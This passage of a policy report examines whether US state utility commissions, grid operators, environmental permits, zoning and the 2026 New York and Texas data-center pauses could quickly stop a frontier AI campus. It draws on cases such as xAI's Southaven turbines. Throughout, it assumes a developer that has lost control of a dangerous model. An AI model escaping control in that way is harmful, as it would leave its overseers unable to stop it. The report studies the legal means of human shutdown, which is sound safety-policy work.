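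This provision covers only load connected after December 31, 2025, and exempts critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities. Coverage depends on the voltage and the date of connection, and the section sets no 75-megawatt minimum. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* reads it the same way, though news reports often describe it as a rule for large loads. A data center that connected in 2025 therefore falls outside the new duty, but a utility's older outage plans might still include it.

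Senate Bill 6 also created a voluntary program in which ERCOT pays customers with demand of at least 75 MW to use less power when an emergency is expected. Participants get at least 24 hours' notice and must stay at the lower level until the emergency ends or they can safely return to normal use. The program excludes customers that already cut their use when wholesale prices rise. Because the program is voluntary, a company that refuses to stop a dangerous model would probably not join.

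All of these powers to cut a customer's use depend on an actual or expected grid shortage, not on the customer's conduct. When supply is ample, ERCOT would have no reason under this law to cut off even a dangerous data center. The cuts also end when supply recovers. In the winter storm of February 2021, one of the worst emergencies in ERCOT's history, the forced outages lasted about three days.

Still, the law is useful to anyone who wants to be able to stop a data center quickly. New sites on the high-voltage network must have a working way to cut their load and a utility that knows how to use it. If the legislature later made loss of control over an AI system another trigger for a cut, much of the engineering needed to cut off grid power would already exist.

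### How far the Texas rules had got

The commission had until December 31, 2026, to put the law into effect. It divided the work into five sets of rules.

| Subject of the rules | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evidence needed before ERCOT includes a large load in its forecasts | Adopted in February 2026 |
| New large loads that share a site with an existing power plant | Adopted in March 2026 |
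| Standards for connecting large loads | Adopted on September 18, 2026 |
| Payments for reducing demand in an emergency | Proposed on July 30, with comments due by September 4 |
| Charges for using the transmission network | Staff were still revising the proposal |

The connection standards are the most important of the five for a new data center, and the commission softened them before adopting them. It dropped a non-refundable connection fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). The March draft had set the fee at $50,000 per megawatt, which would have added $35 million for the campus. Developers still have to make non-refundable payments toward construction, post substantial security and eventually sign contracts with long-term minimum bills, according to the National Law Review's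 *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026).

The commission softened these rules while the governor was holding up new connections. Senate Bill 6 helps explain why, since it requires the commission to write standards that support business development while keeping the grid reliable and limiting the risk that other customers pay for unused lines. A commission with that mandate will try to connect serious projects on fair terms. It would need a different mandate to look for reasons to keep frontier AI off the grid.

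The rules on transmission charges were the furthest behind. Texas bases these charges on a customer's use during four peak periods, and commission staff want to use twelve instead, according to Ring's *Latest Texas PUC Staff Transmission Cost Recovery Rules*. A data center that can briefly reduce its load can avoid four peaks more easily than twelve. The change would probably raise some data centers' bills, but it would not give anyone new authority to disconnect them.

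The rules on shared sites do expressly allow the commission to refuse some arrangements. If a new large load would draw power directly from a plant that was already registered as a stand-alone generator in September 2025, ERCOT has up to 120 days to study the effects. The commission then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it or impose conditions that keep the grid reliable, such as a duty to reduce load during certain events. If the commission misses its deadline, the arrangement counts as approved. The example campus would probably avoid this process because its turbines serve the campus and were never a separate plant. The full process can take 180 days, nearly twice as long as the campus's whole training run, which gives a sense of a commission's normal pace.

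Texas officials recognize that the commission's authority has gaps. In July 2026 Abbott released three recommendations for the 2027 legislature, with a letter from the commission's chair, Thomas Gleeson. One would clarify the commission's authority to impose reliability requirements on large computing customers, including instructions to reduce load that come directly from ERCOT. Under Senate Bill 6, ERCOT currently works through the utility. Another would require data centers to register with both the commission and ERCOT.

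The remaining recommendation would extend the Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act to large computing loads. That 2021 law aims to keep companies with ties to certain foreign governments out of critical infrastructure. Extending it would let Texas consider who owns a data center as well as how much power it uses. The extension would not cover an American company's loss of control over its own model, but it suggests that a legislature can add grounds for restricting power that are unrelated to a shortage.

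### Tariffs in other states

Pennsylvania's commission addressed some of the same problems with a model tariff. According to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026), the final order covers customers of 50 MW or more and groups of nearby customers that together reach 100 MW. The model gives utilities guidance, and the commission will settle the details when each utility files its own tariff.

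The Pennsylvania threshold counts a site's total load, including power from its own plants, so the example campus would count as 1,000 MW even though it takes only 700 MW from the grid. A new customer of that size would have three to five years to build up to its full load and would then remain bound by the contract for at least five more years. It would also pay for any network upgrade that the utility would not otherwise have needed, even if other customers benefit, unless the upgrade was already part of an approved long-term plan.

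The customer owes minimum charges even if it chooses to reduce or end its service. This protects households from paying for a substation that nobody uses, but it also reduces what a company saves by stopping its computers, though the effect on a frontier developer would probably be small. It is less clear who should pay if the state orders the customer to stop, and a utility would want to know before cutting off one of its largest sources of revenue.

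Existing customers in Pennsylvania keep their old terms unless they opt in to the new ones. Texas's curtailment duty similarly covers only load connected after 2025. Regulators find it easier to impose terms on a customer that still needs a connection, so in both states the data centers already running have the fewest new obligations.

Other states passed laws in 2026 about who pays. According to McGuireWoods, Oklahoma requires separate tariffs for large data centers, and New Jersey created a class of large-load customers who can reduce some of their obligations by funding energy efficiency and storage for others. Oklahoma's law is useful evidence on discrimination because the legislature directed regulators to treat data centers as a separate class. But the class exists to allocate costs, and two data centers of the same size would pay on the same terms regardless of what they computed.

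State commissions also have some say in who loses power first. PJM, the grid operator for Chicago and much of the Midwest and East Coast, wanted large new users to arrange extra power or risk being cut off first in an emergency. FERC rejected that part of PJM's plan in 2026 and left the order of cuts to the states, FOX 32 Chicago reported. A commission in the region could therefore try to have data centers cut off first, but the rule would apply only when the grid ran short of power.

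### Suppliers outside the commission's control

Commissions mainly regulate investor-owned utilities. Many cities own their utilities, and many rural areas buy power from customer-owned cooperatives. In these places, a city council or an elected board usually sets the terms of service, and the commission has a limited role or none.

Texas exempts municipal utilities and cooperatives from most of its rules on competitive electricity markets, but the legislature applied the curtailment and shared-site sections of Senate Bill 6 to them. It also barred the commission from limiting these utilities' authority to impose extra requirements on large loads. A city that owns its utility could therefore be stricter than the state. It could also act quickly, since the council would not need to persuade a separate company. A rural cooperative might be more reluctant, because a single data center could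 provide a large part of its income.

A site that generates all its own power and has no grid connection is even further from the commission's control, because it has no tariff to change and no grid supply to curtail. Stricter rules may encourage more such sites by making grid power slower and more expensive to get. After Abbott's August 2026 order, the commentary on Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider ways to start operating without going through ERCOT's connection process.

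### Who could cut the campus's 700 megawatts

We assume the example campus buys its power from an investor-owned utility that the commission regulates. On day 60 of the training run, the campus is up to date on its bills and the grid has plenty of power. The times below are rough estimates.

| Who acts | Legal ground | Likely speed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Its own decision | Minutes to hours | It can't or won't act |
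| Utility alone | Unpaid bills, breach of terms or a dangerous condition | Minutes for a clear hazard; otherwise days or weeks | The bills are paid, and the danger is not electrical |
| Grid operator, through the utility | Grid shortage | Minutes | There is no shortage |
| Utility commission | Breach of a rule or tariff, or an emergency order if state law allows one | Days for an emergency order; months for an ordinary case | No rule covers what a customer computes |
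| Court | A legal claim that justifies an immediate order | Days | Someone has to bring the claim and prove the danger |

The utility can physically cut the supply, and its quickest legal route would be the rule that allows disconnection for dangerous conditions. Utilities wrote such rules for hazards like faulty wiring, where the electricity itself could hurt someone. The utility could argue that the power is sustaining a danger to the public, which is true in a sense. But the electrical equipment would be working properly, and the operator would argue that the rule doesn't cover software. If a court later agreed with the operator, the utility could owe damages for the interrupted computing run. The utility's lawyers would probably want a written order from a public official before it cut the power.

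The commission could give the utility that protection. In a state that allows emergency orders before a full hearing, it could issue one within days, based on the developer's own admission. The operator would appeal, arguing that the commission regulates electricity, and might well win. An ordinary case would be too slow, because the run has only 40 days left.

If the governor suspended the notice rules, a willing utility could disconnect the campus the same day, although it would still need a lawful reason. This would depend heavily on cooperation between the governor, the commission and the utility. If the operator also agreed, the utility could lower the supply at its customer's request.

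Moving the campus to Texas would not change much. If it had connected in 2026, its utility would have the equipment and procedure Senate Bill 6 requires. If supplies ran out on a hot August evening, ERCOT could use them, and the campus might lose its 700 MW for a few hours. When the shortage ended, the utility would restore power and training could resume.

Even with a valid order, the utility might not cut all 700 MW at once. When a customer that large suddenly disconnects, the grid briefly has more power than it needs, which can disturb other equipment. The utility would want to warn the grid operator and, if it had time, reduce the load in steps. The state would also need a way to stop the campus's turbines.

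## Can environmental and land-use permits stop a data center?

An agency can keep a data center from opening by refusing a single permit. To revoke a permit for one that is already running, it generally needs a reason related to what the permit covers, such as air pollution or an unsafe building. On the example campus, the most important permit is the one for the 300 MW of gas turbines.

### The permits a large site needs

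Some permits are discretionary, meaning an agency may use its judgment to refuse them or attach conditions. Officials must grant the others once the applicant meets the listed requirements. The usual division is below, though states differ.

| Permit or review | Who usually issues it | Is it discretionary? |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit for gas turbines | State environmental agency, or a county agency in some areas | Partly; the agency judges the pollution controls but usually has to approve a plant that meets the standards |
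| Air permit for backup generators | The same agency | Often not; many states offer a standard permit with fixed terms |
| Water withdrawal | State water agency or river basin commission; a site that buys city water may not need one | Often, especially where water is scarce |
| Wastewater discharge | State environmental agency in most states; the local sewer authority if the water goes to a sewer | Partly |
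| Stormwater | State environmental agency in most states | Rarely; the builder files a notice and follows standard rules |
| Filling wetlands | US Army Corps of Engineers, after the state certifies the effect on water quality | Yes |
| Environmental review | The agency deciding on the project, in the states that require a review | The review is not a permit, but its findings can support a refusal |
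| Zoning | City or county | Yes for a rezoning or special permit; no if the zone already allows data centers |
| Building and occupancy | City or county | Rarely; officials check the plans and the building against a code |

The air permit gives a state the most control over a site that makes its own power. Under the federal Clean Air Act, a large new plant in an area that meets air quality standards needs a Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) permit before construction. For turbines like the campus's, this generally applies to plants that could emit at least 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The applicant must use the best available pollution controls and show that the area's air will still meet federal standards. In most states, a state agency issues these permits under a plan that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved.

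Texas requires most new industrial projects that emit air pollutants to get approval before construction, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Plans 4.3GW Texas AI Data Centre Powered by Bloom Fuel Cells*. SpaceX applied in November 2026 to install about 4.3 GW of gas-fed fuel cells at an AI site near its Starbase launch complex. *83 дня вместо нескольких лет. SpaceX с рекордной скоростью построила огромный дата-центр* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an initial gas plant there with 35 turbines, about 750 MW of capacity and no connection to the public grid. With no grid service to regulate, Texas would have to rely heavily on the air permit to stop the data center.

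An agency has limited freedom to refuse even a discretionary air permit. When Mississippi considered 41 permanent turbines for Elon Musk's xAI, the head of the state's air division said that state and EPA modeling showed the area would still meet national standards (Our Tupelo's *State board approves xAI permit* (2026)). An agency would have trouble defending a refusal after a finding like that.

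States can, however, set stricter emission limits than the federal ones under section 116 of the Clean Air Act, with exceptions mainly for vehicles and other mobile engines. Some legislatures have barred their own agencies from doing so. Elsewhere, a strict enough limit might make on-site gas power impractical. But section 116 is about controlling air pollution, so a limit on turbines that power frontier AI but not on identical turbines at a steel mill would be hard to defend.

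### Taking back a permit

When an agency withholds a new permit, the developer has to show why it should be granted. New York and Texas relied on this when they paused new data centers in 2026. To suspend or revoke an existing permit, the agency has to justify its decision, and the facility normally keeps running in the meantime.

Large sources of air pollution need operating permits, for which federal rules set the minimum procedure. A state may revoke a permit only for cause, such as a breach of its terms, false information in the application or a finding that the permit does not ensure compliance with air law. The state agency must give at least 30 days' notice before reopening the permit, unless an emergency justifies less. It then follows the same steps as for a new permit, including at least 30 days of public comment. The holder can usually appeal the result.

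Many states also let an agency suspend a permit immediately if it finds that public health, safety or welfare requires emergency action. The agency must then promptly start a proceeding in which the permit holder can respond. This faster procedure is modeled on a 1961 template for state administrative law.

A state's lawyers could argue that "public safety" is broad enough to cover an AI system that its own developer calls out of control. The permit holder would answer that the clause only lets the agency act before the hearing. At the hearing, the agency would still need grounds under the air statute, and a dangerous model does not violate an emission limit. The permit holder's argument seems stronger, but even if the agency eventually lost, it could have stopped the turbines for several days.

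Section 303 of the Clean Air Act gives EPA emergency power to order a polluter to stop when its emissions present an imminent and substantial danger, and state plans must include comparable authority. In May 2021, EPA used section 303 to order the Limetree Bay oil refinery on St. Croix to stop for 60 days after it showered oil droplets on nearby homes. EPA acted quickly against a large working plant because the plant's own emissions were hurting people. A state could do the same if emissions from a data center's turbines were harming the neighbors.

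Inspectors could also look for an ordinary violation. A plant with dozens of emission limits may well have broken one, but agencies usually settle such cases with a fine and a schedule for repairs. Mississippi's environmental agency listed 42 negotiated settlements, called agreed orders, on the agenda for a single commission meeting in August 2026 (MDEQ (2026)). An agency that normally settles would have to explain to a judge why it had ordered a shutdown for this violation instead.

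### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The longest permit dispute over a frontier AI site concerns xAI, now part of SpaceX. According to Lawfare, the company built data centers around Memphis, Tennessee, and supplied its own electricity rather than wait for grid power.

The dispute began in Memphis, where the Shelby County Health Department gave xAI a permit for 15 permanent gas turbines in 2025. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed in July on behalf of the civil rights organization NAACP and a local group, arguing that turbines had been running there without a permit before the approval. The county's air pollution board voted six to one in December to dismiss the appeal, the Memphis Flyer reported. Board members were skeptical of the turbines but found the permit valid, according to The Daily Memphian's *While board finds xAI's air emissions permit valid, they were skeptical*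 (2025).

xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2, its next data center in Memphis, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Tennessee's agencies therefore had no authority over the turbines, and Mississippi's had none over the computers.

On July 29, 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech that it needed no air permit for its turbines. The agency treated them as "mobile sources" because they sat on trailers and each would stay for no more than 12 months. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. The company started with 18 in August and kept adding them without telling the state in advance. When the count reached 46 in May 2026, the agency told Mississippi Today that xAI did not have to notify it (*State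 sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, 2026).

In January 2026, the month Colossus 2 began operating, the EPA finalized a rule clarifying that pollution controls also apply to temporary turbines (Insurance Journal's *Why the Trump Administration Is Defending Musk's xAI Data Centers in Court* (2026)). In March, Mississippi's permit board approved the 41 permanent turbines, which have a combined capacity of 1.2 GW. The NAACP and its allies appealed that permit on April 9 (NAACP 2026).

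On April 14 the NAACP also sued over the temporary turbines in federal court, under a Clean Air Act provision that lets private citizens enforce the law. It counted at least 27 turbines that had at least 495 MW of capacity and could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the usual PSD threshold. On May 6 it asked the judge for a preliminary injunction to stop the turbines while the case continued (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026)).

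The lawsuit did not stop the plant from growing. An inventory attached to the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists 69 turbines with their arrival dates. By those dates, xAI had 37 on site when the NAACP sued and added 32 over the next three months. The added turbines had a nameplate capacity of 900 MW, three times that of the example campus's turbines.

The federal government and the state both defended xAI. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that only the executive branch may decide when to enforce federal environmental law. It also cited national security, because the government relies on a government version of xAI's Grok model that the data center powers (E&E News' *Trump DOJ wants to sideline citizens in pollution fights*). No court had accepted the enforcement argument before, according to Harvard's Environmental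 and Energy Law Program. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, warned that shutting down the turbines would cause an "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy" (Our Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)).

On July 30 the state and the company signed the agreed order, accepting that the turbines had not violated Mississippi's permit rules. MZX agreed to bring in no more temporary turbines and to retire the existing ones by set dates, the last on July 14, 2027. The order lets 13 units run past their original 12-month limit because supply problems had delayed the permanent plant. Any turbine not retired by its deadline loses its exemption and becomes subject to ordinary permit rules, which the state would have to enforce because the order contains no automatic shutdown.

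The NAACP did better in court. Judge Debra Brown rejected the Justice Department's motion in October 2026 and xAI's motion to dismiss on October 30. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air plan and that the state's letter did not bind the court (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). But these rulings only allowed the lawsuit to continue. The judge had not yet decided the injunction request, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The request was then 177 days old, and the example campus could have finished its 100-day training run in that time.

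In November, seven months after the appeal, Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the permanent turbines after a two-day hearing (Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*). On November 30, Setty (2026) reported in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* that the federal government had asked for permission to appeal Brown's refusal to end the case.

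Colossus 2 has kept operating throughout. The company had removed 11 temporary turbines by the end of August (Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven*). The schedule allows the other 58 to still be there in early December, though the company may have removed some early. The Tennessee Valley Authority has since connected the site to its grid. Musk says the connection will supply almost a gigawatt, but the utility has not confirmed that figure (Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*). A court order against the turbines would therefore disrupt Colossus 2 less now than in May.

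The threat of penalties evidently did not slow xAI. The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the original 27 turbines as one violation, penalties could reach about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. Reeves puts the company's investment in Mississippi data centers at $20 billion, so it might accept even penalties of that size to start early.

Southaven is less useful as evidence of what a state determined to stop a data center could do, because Mississippi wanted the turbines to run. The state could have refused the exemption in July 2025, before the first turbine arrived, or withdrawn it when the number of turbines passed 40. The NAACP had to ask a federal judge to overrule the regulator, which is slower and harder. Still, the economic reasons Reeves gave would weigh on most governors with a similar site in their state.

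### Local zoning and moratoria

In a local moratorium, a city or county uses its zoning power to temporarily stop accepting or approving applications for a type of project while it studies the effects and writes permanent rules. California law expressly allows a city or county to adopt an urgent ban for 45 days and extend it to a total of two years, with a four-fifths vote each time.

Where no statute mentions moratoriums, local governments rely on their general zoning or police powers. This is a problem for most Texas counties, which lack general zoning power. Hill County passed a one-year ban anyway and rescinded it a week after a developer sued, according to *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums* (Tom's Hardware).

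By August 2026 more than 150 local jurisdictions had enacted bans on new data centers, according to BGR's *Why Are So Many US States Trying To Ban Data Centers?*. McGuireWoods counted more than 100, but only for 2026. Both totals include temporary and permanent bans. The jurisdictions range from Denver to small Alabama cities such as Leeds and Springville, and in Indiana whole counties have refused data centers.

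Moratoriums often seem to last a year, judging by Hill County and the California cities that BGR describes, though no source gives an average. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban in June 2026 with 88% support. Longmont, Colorado, instead capped data centers' energy use at 5% of the regional grid's capacity.

Local bans have already blocked or delayed $64 billion in projects, according to an estimate from the tracking group Data Center Watch that McGuireWoods cites. But BGR reports that more than 1,500 data centers are under construction in the country, and a developer that one county turns away can often try another.

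A moratorium has little effect on a data center that is already operating. When a city changes its zoning, a lawful existing business can normally stay as a "nonconforming use", although the city can often stop it from expanding. Building and fire officials can order people out of a dangerous structure immediately, and a fire in a data center's batteries would justify such an order. A runaway model would justify one only if it had made the building unsafe by tampering with the cooling or electrical equipment.

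### The campus's 300 megawatts

Suppose the example campus's turbines have a valid operating permit and meet its limits. On day 60 of the training run, the environmental agency starts an ordinary revocation. The agency must give 30 days' notice and allow 30 days of public comment, so it could not finish before day 120, and the run ends on day 100. The governor could suspend some state procedures but not the federal minimum procedures. Federal rules allow shorter notice in an emergency, but the agency would still need a cause that air law recognizes.

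An emergency suspension would be much faster. The agency's lawyers could write one in a day, relying on the developer's admission that it had lost control, and serve it on the permit holder, which might be a subsidiary, as in Southaven. Operators can shut down a gas turbine in minutes, so if they obeyed, the 300 MW could be offline by day 61 or 62. The permit holder would ask a court to lift the suspension and would probably succeed, because nothing is wrong with the turbines' emissions. The ruling could take a day or several weeks, depending mostly on how much the judge feared the model.

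If the operators ignored the order, the agency would have to go to court itself. Air inspectors, who measure turbine exhaust, are not trained to take over the controls, so the agency would need the governor's emergency powers or a cooperative gas supplier to stop the turbines by force.

The state would have a stronger case if the turbines had neither a permit nor an exemption. It could then order the owner to shut them down for that reason alone, without having to connect AI to air pollution, and ask a state court to enforce the order within days. The owner could object that the state had tolerated the turbines until it became worried about the model, but operating without a required permit would still be a violation.

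In either case, the state would also need to check for diesel generators, which most large data centers keep for blackouts. Federal air rules set no time limit on running these generators in an emergency, and a sudden loss of grid power could well count as one. A state that cut grid power to stop a model might therefore give the operator legal grounds to run its generators.

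## What happened when New York and Texas paused data centers in 2026?

In the summer of 2026 the governors of New York and Texas told state agencies to stop approving new data centers, and the agencies largely complied. Neither governor appears to have used emergency powers. New York's pause had no fixed end date and was apparently still in force in early December. Texas resumed issuing environmental permits after less than eight weeks, but its governor-elect had promised a stricter pause from January.

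### New York's bill and executive order

New York's legislature acted before its governor, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, in the last hours of the session. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would impose a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The law firm Hodgson Russ lists the bill's provisions for after the pause: public hearings, new electric and water rate classes for large data centers, and targets for renewable energy and efficiency.

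Instead of signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62 on July 14, with a threshold of 50 MW. A 30 MW data center, which the bill would have stopped, can therefore still get its permits. According to The National Law Review, a member of her administration called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued.

The order tells the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to hold applications for discretionary permits to build or expand a data center that uses, or could use, at least 50 MW. These can include air, water and wetlands permits. A developer can't get under the threshold by dividing a campus into smaller buildings, because the order treats facilities on adjoining sites as one data center (Phillips Lytle, 2026). The order could affect a large amount of planned capacity. In May 2026, data centers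 seeking nearly 12 GW were waiting to connect to New York's grid, and more than 8 GW of those requests had arrived in 2025.

The order also has large exemptions. The department can keep working on any application it had deemed complete before July 14. State law generally gives it deadlines for deciding complete applications, which may be why Hochul exempted them. Local permits are exempt too, so a project that needs only zoning and building approval can go ahead. The order also exempts data centers used primarily for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. Another exemption covers the activities of Empire AI, a consortium that provides AI computing to the state's research institutions (National Law Review, 2026).

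The research exemption could become a problem if New York wanted to use the order against frontier AI. Developers describe much of their work as research, and one might argue that a campus built to train experimental models is primarily a research facility. The department would probably reject this argument, since the exemption's examples are fields like quantum computing and biomedicine. But Hochul's staff were evidently thinking about hospitals and universities, and the list doesn't distinguish safe experiments from dangerous ones.

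Local officials in Orangetown, north of New York City, used a power they already had to slow a data center project that the governor's order did not cover. DataBank wants to add 15 MW to its data center there. Its lawyer told the Rockland County Business Journal (2026) that the site would stay below 50 MW even after the expansion, so the order does not apply. The town's planning board then voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review.

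Hochul's pause ends when the state's Department of Public Service, which works for the utility commission, completes a broad study called a generic environmental impact statement. The study covers energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. Hochul expects it to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, so a slow study would prolong the pause. The department must also hold a technical conference on grid connections by December 31, 2026, and publish detailed proposals by February 12, 2027.

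The state is meanwhile preparing to approve data centers on better terms. Its economic development agency has proposed that developers contribute about $1 million per megawatt to the communities where they build. The proposal would still allow a campus like the 1,000-megawatt example, but its developer would owe about $1 billion.

The bill still appeared to be waiting for Hochul's decision in early December. Hodgson Russ thought she would probably veto it by the end of the year. New York's legislature often sends bills to the governor months after passing them, so a long wait is not unusual. Without the bill, the pause rests only on an order that Hochul or a later governor could withdraw at any time.

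### Texas: from a letter about bills to a halt on connections

Texas reached its pause in several steps. On June 10, Abbott (2026) wrote to Thomas Gleeson, chair of the utility commission, and Pablo Vegas, head of ERCOT. He told the commission to make data centers pay for all their electric infrastructure and to ensure that connecting them would lower household bills. He also told both bodies to review their powers and report by July 17 on what they had done, which statutes limited them and what new laws they needed. They replied on time, and Gleeson asked the legislature for more authority.

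The June letter did not stop any project by itself, but at least one company changed its plans. In July the developer Diode dropped a proposed data center in Henderson County, telling county officials that the project did not meet the governor's directives or the community's expectations. This account comes from *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott’s Standards* (2026), published by the Office of the Texas Governor, and that office had an obvious interest in crediting Abbott. Diode may also have had commercial reasons to withdraw.

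On August 3, Abbott (2026) halted approvals in a second letter, directing the commission and ERCOT to audit every data center in the connection process before approving any more. They were to deny a connection to any project that failed to cooperate. One of his reasons was that companies had ignored an earlier state survey about water and power. Only 28 of the 377 companies the commission had notified replied, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

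ERCOT obeyed the governor within days. Akin's *Texas Pauses Data Center Interconnections Pending Statewide Audit* (2026) reports that ERCOT was due to sort the Batch Zero projects into categories by August 7 but announced that it would not. It did not ask the commission for a "good cause" exception, which is permission to depart from its rules for a good reason, until August 10, three days after the deadline.

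Some preparation continued. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) notes that ERCOT did not ask to postpone the study's April results and asked to keep including large loads in its periodic grid stability checks. Six were expected in the August check and as many as seventeen in November. Passing that check would not entitle a project to switch on. Gibson Dunn concluded that the August directive was not a moratorium on data center development, although Abbott presented it as a pause.

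The halt was narrower than Abbott's letter suggests. ERCOT said it had authority to stop connections only for data centers requesting at least 75 MW, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Smaller sites could proceed, as could sites that built their own power plants and stayed off the grid. El Paso, the Panhandle and parts of East Texas lie outside ERCOT's grid. ERCOT planned to question projects between 25 and 75 MW, which together requested about 8.8 GW, but did not claim authority to stop them.

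### The freeze on environmental permits

Abbott closed part of this gap on September 14, when he told the Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, to join the audit and enforce its own survey of water use. A data center that fails to return the survey commits a criminal offense and becomes ineligible for state water permits, including amendments and renewals, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Orders TCEQ to Pause All Permit Issuance* (2026).

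A week later he wrote to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), the state's environmental agency, telling it to issue no permits to data center projects until ERCOT had finished its review. He also wrote that no other state agency should move ahead with approvals, as *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) and other news reports noted. The pause applied to projects with no grid connection and to separate companies building power plants mainly to serve data centers, so a developer could not avoid it by putting the turbines in another company's name.

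Abbott's stated reason was that the agencies needed the audit's information to make good decisions, not that the projects would pollute too much. That reason is easy to defend for a short delay, because an agency can sensibly ask for more facts. It gets harder to defend as the months pass, and it no longer applies once the agencies have the information.

The letter was less clear about permits that need little or no decision by an official. Under a Texas standard permit, a developer registers a project and may begin construction within 45 days unless the agency's executive director objects. For some smaller sources of pollution, a developer only has to claim a permit that already exists in the rules. If the agency paused by doing nothing, these projects would go ahead, because they do not need its active approval.

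Some approvals still went through in Texas after Abbott's letter. In October, the watchdog groups FracTracker and Public Citizen identified 35 actions that TCEQ had taken on data center projects since the letter (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). In 14 cases, the agency had assigned engineers or fast-tracked the application. It had also certified seven emissions estimates and published three public notices. Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause covered approving permits, not processing them, and that the agency had approved none.

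On that reading, these 24 steps were allowed. The other 11 are harder to explain because they were approvals of stormwater runoff coverage, which large construction sites need before they can clear and grade land. *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits* (Foxhall, 2026) reported Public Citizen's more cautious count of at least six new stormwater permits. The day after the groups published their findings, TCEQ said it had suspended those permits. It then shut down its entire electronic filing system and required paper applications that staff could check by hand, which suggests the automated system had kept approving projects after the governor's letter.

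Any state that pauses data centers could make the same mistake, because officials first have to identify which applications belong to data centers, and a stormwater coverage form may describe only a builder and a plot of land. TCEQ was still screening its pending applications four weeks after Abbott's letter.

### Permits resume after the election

Abbott lost the election on November 3 to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa. Two days later ERCOT told the utility commission that 93% of 465 projects had answered its questions. Only about 7% of companies had answered the earlier survey. The two groups were not identical, but the threat of losing a grid connection probably explains much of the difference.

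On Friday, November 13, TCEQ received notice that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the projects' effects on communities, and it resumed reviewing and issuing permits after a 53-day freeze. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, a Texas Tribune story, says the notice came from Abbott's office, while CNA's *Texas resumes issuing data center air permits, regulator says* attributes it to ERCOT.

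ERCOT had not yet published any findings. Abbott had said that after the review TCEQ should approve only audited data centers that followed his directives. When TCEQ resumed, it said it would use its normal process and apply existing state and federal law. Public Citizen called on TCEQ's commissioners to resign.

SpaceX was one of the first beneficiaries. TCEQ issued an air permit for the company's $24 billion data center project at Starbase, according to a Politico report cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The August halt on connections would not have applied to the initial plant because it is off the grid. The state granted the permit before anyone outside the government had seen the audit.

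ERCOT planned to report its full findings to the utility commission on December 10, and the commission planned to discuss them on December 17. The November restart concerned environmental permits, but new grid approvals still depended on the audit under Abbott's August letter. Large projects that needed grid power therefore had more reason to wait for the December meeting.

### Governor-elect Hinojosa's moratorium

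Hinojosa, who takes office as governor on January 19, 2027, promised on October 22 to ban all data center approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans. She wants developers to pay for their own power infrastructure, protect local water sources and hire union workers, and she opposes confidentiality agreements that hide projects from the public, according to Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026). The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026) reported that after the election she repeated that Texas needed to stop until it had these protections and said communities should have a say.

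Her moratorium would differ from Abbott's mainly in how it ends. Abbott's own appointees could clear the way to end his by declaring an audit complete, but ending hers depends on new laws. Her moratorium is therefore harder to end quietly, but legislators control how long it lasts.

*Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, in the newsletter Energy News Beat, reports that she told Fox News she does not think she can stop projects that already have approval. A transcript would make this claim more reliable, but it fits the general rule that revoking a permit is much harder than refusing one. If she is right, she could do little to stop any project that TCEQ permits in the 67 days between November 13 and her inauguration. The investment bank TD Cowen thought this late burst of permits would increase pressure on her to take a firm position, making an early deal with developers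 less likely.

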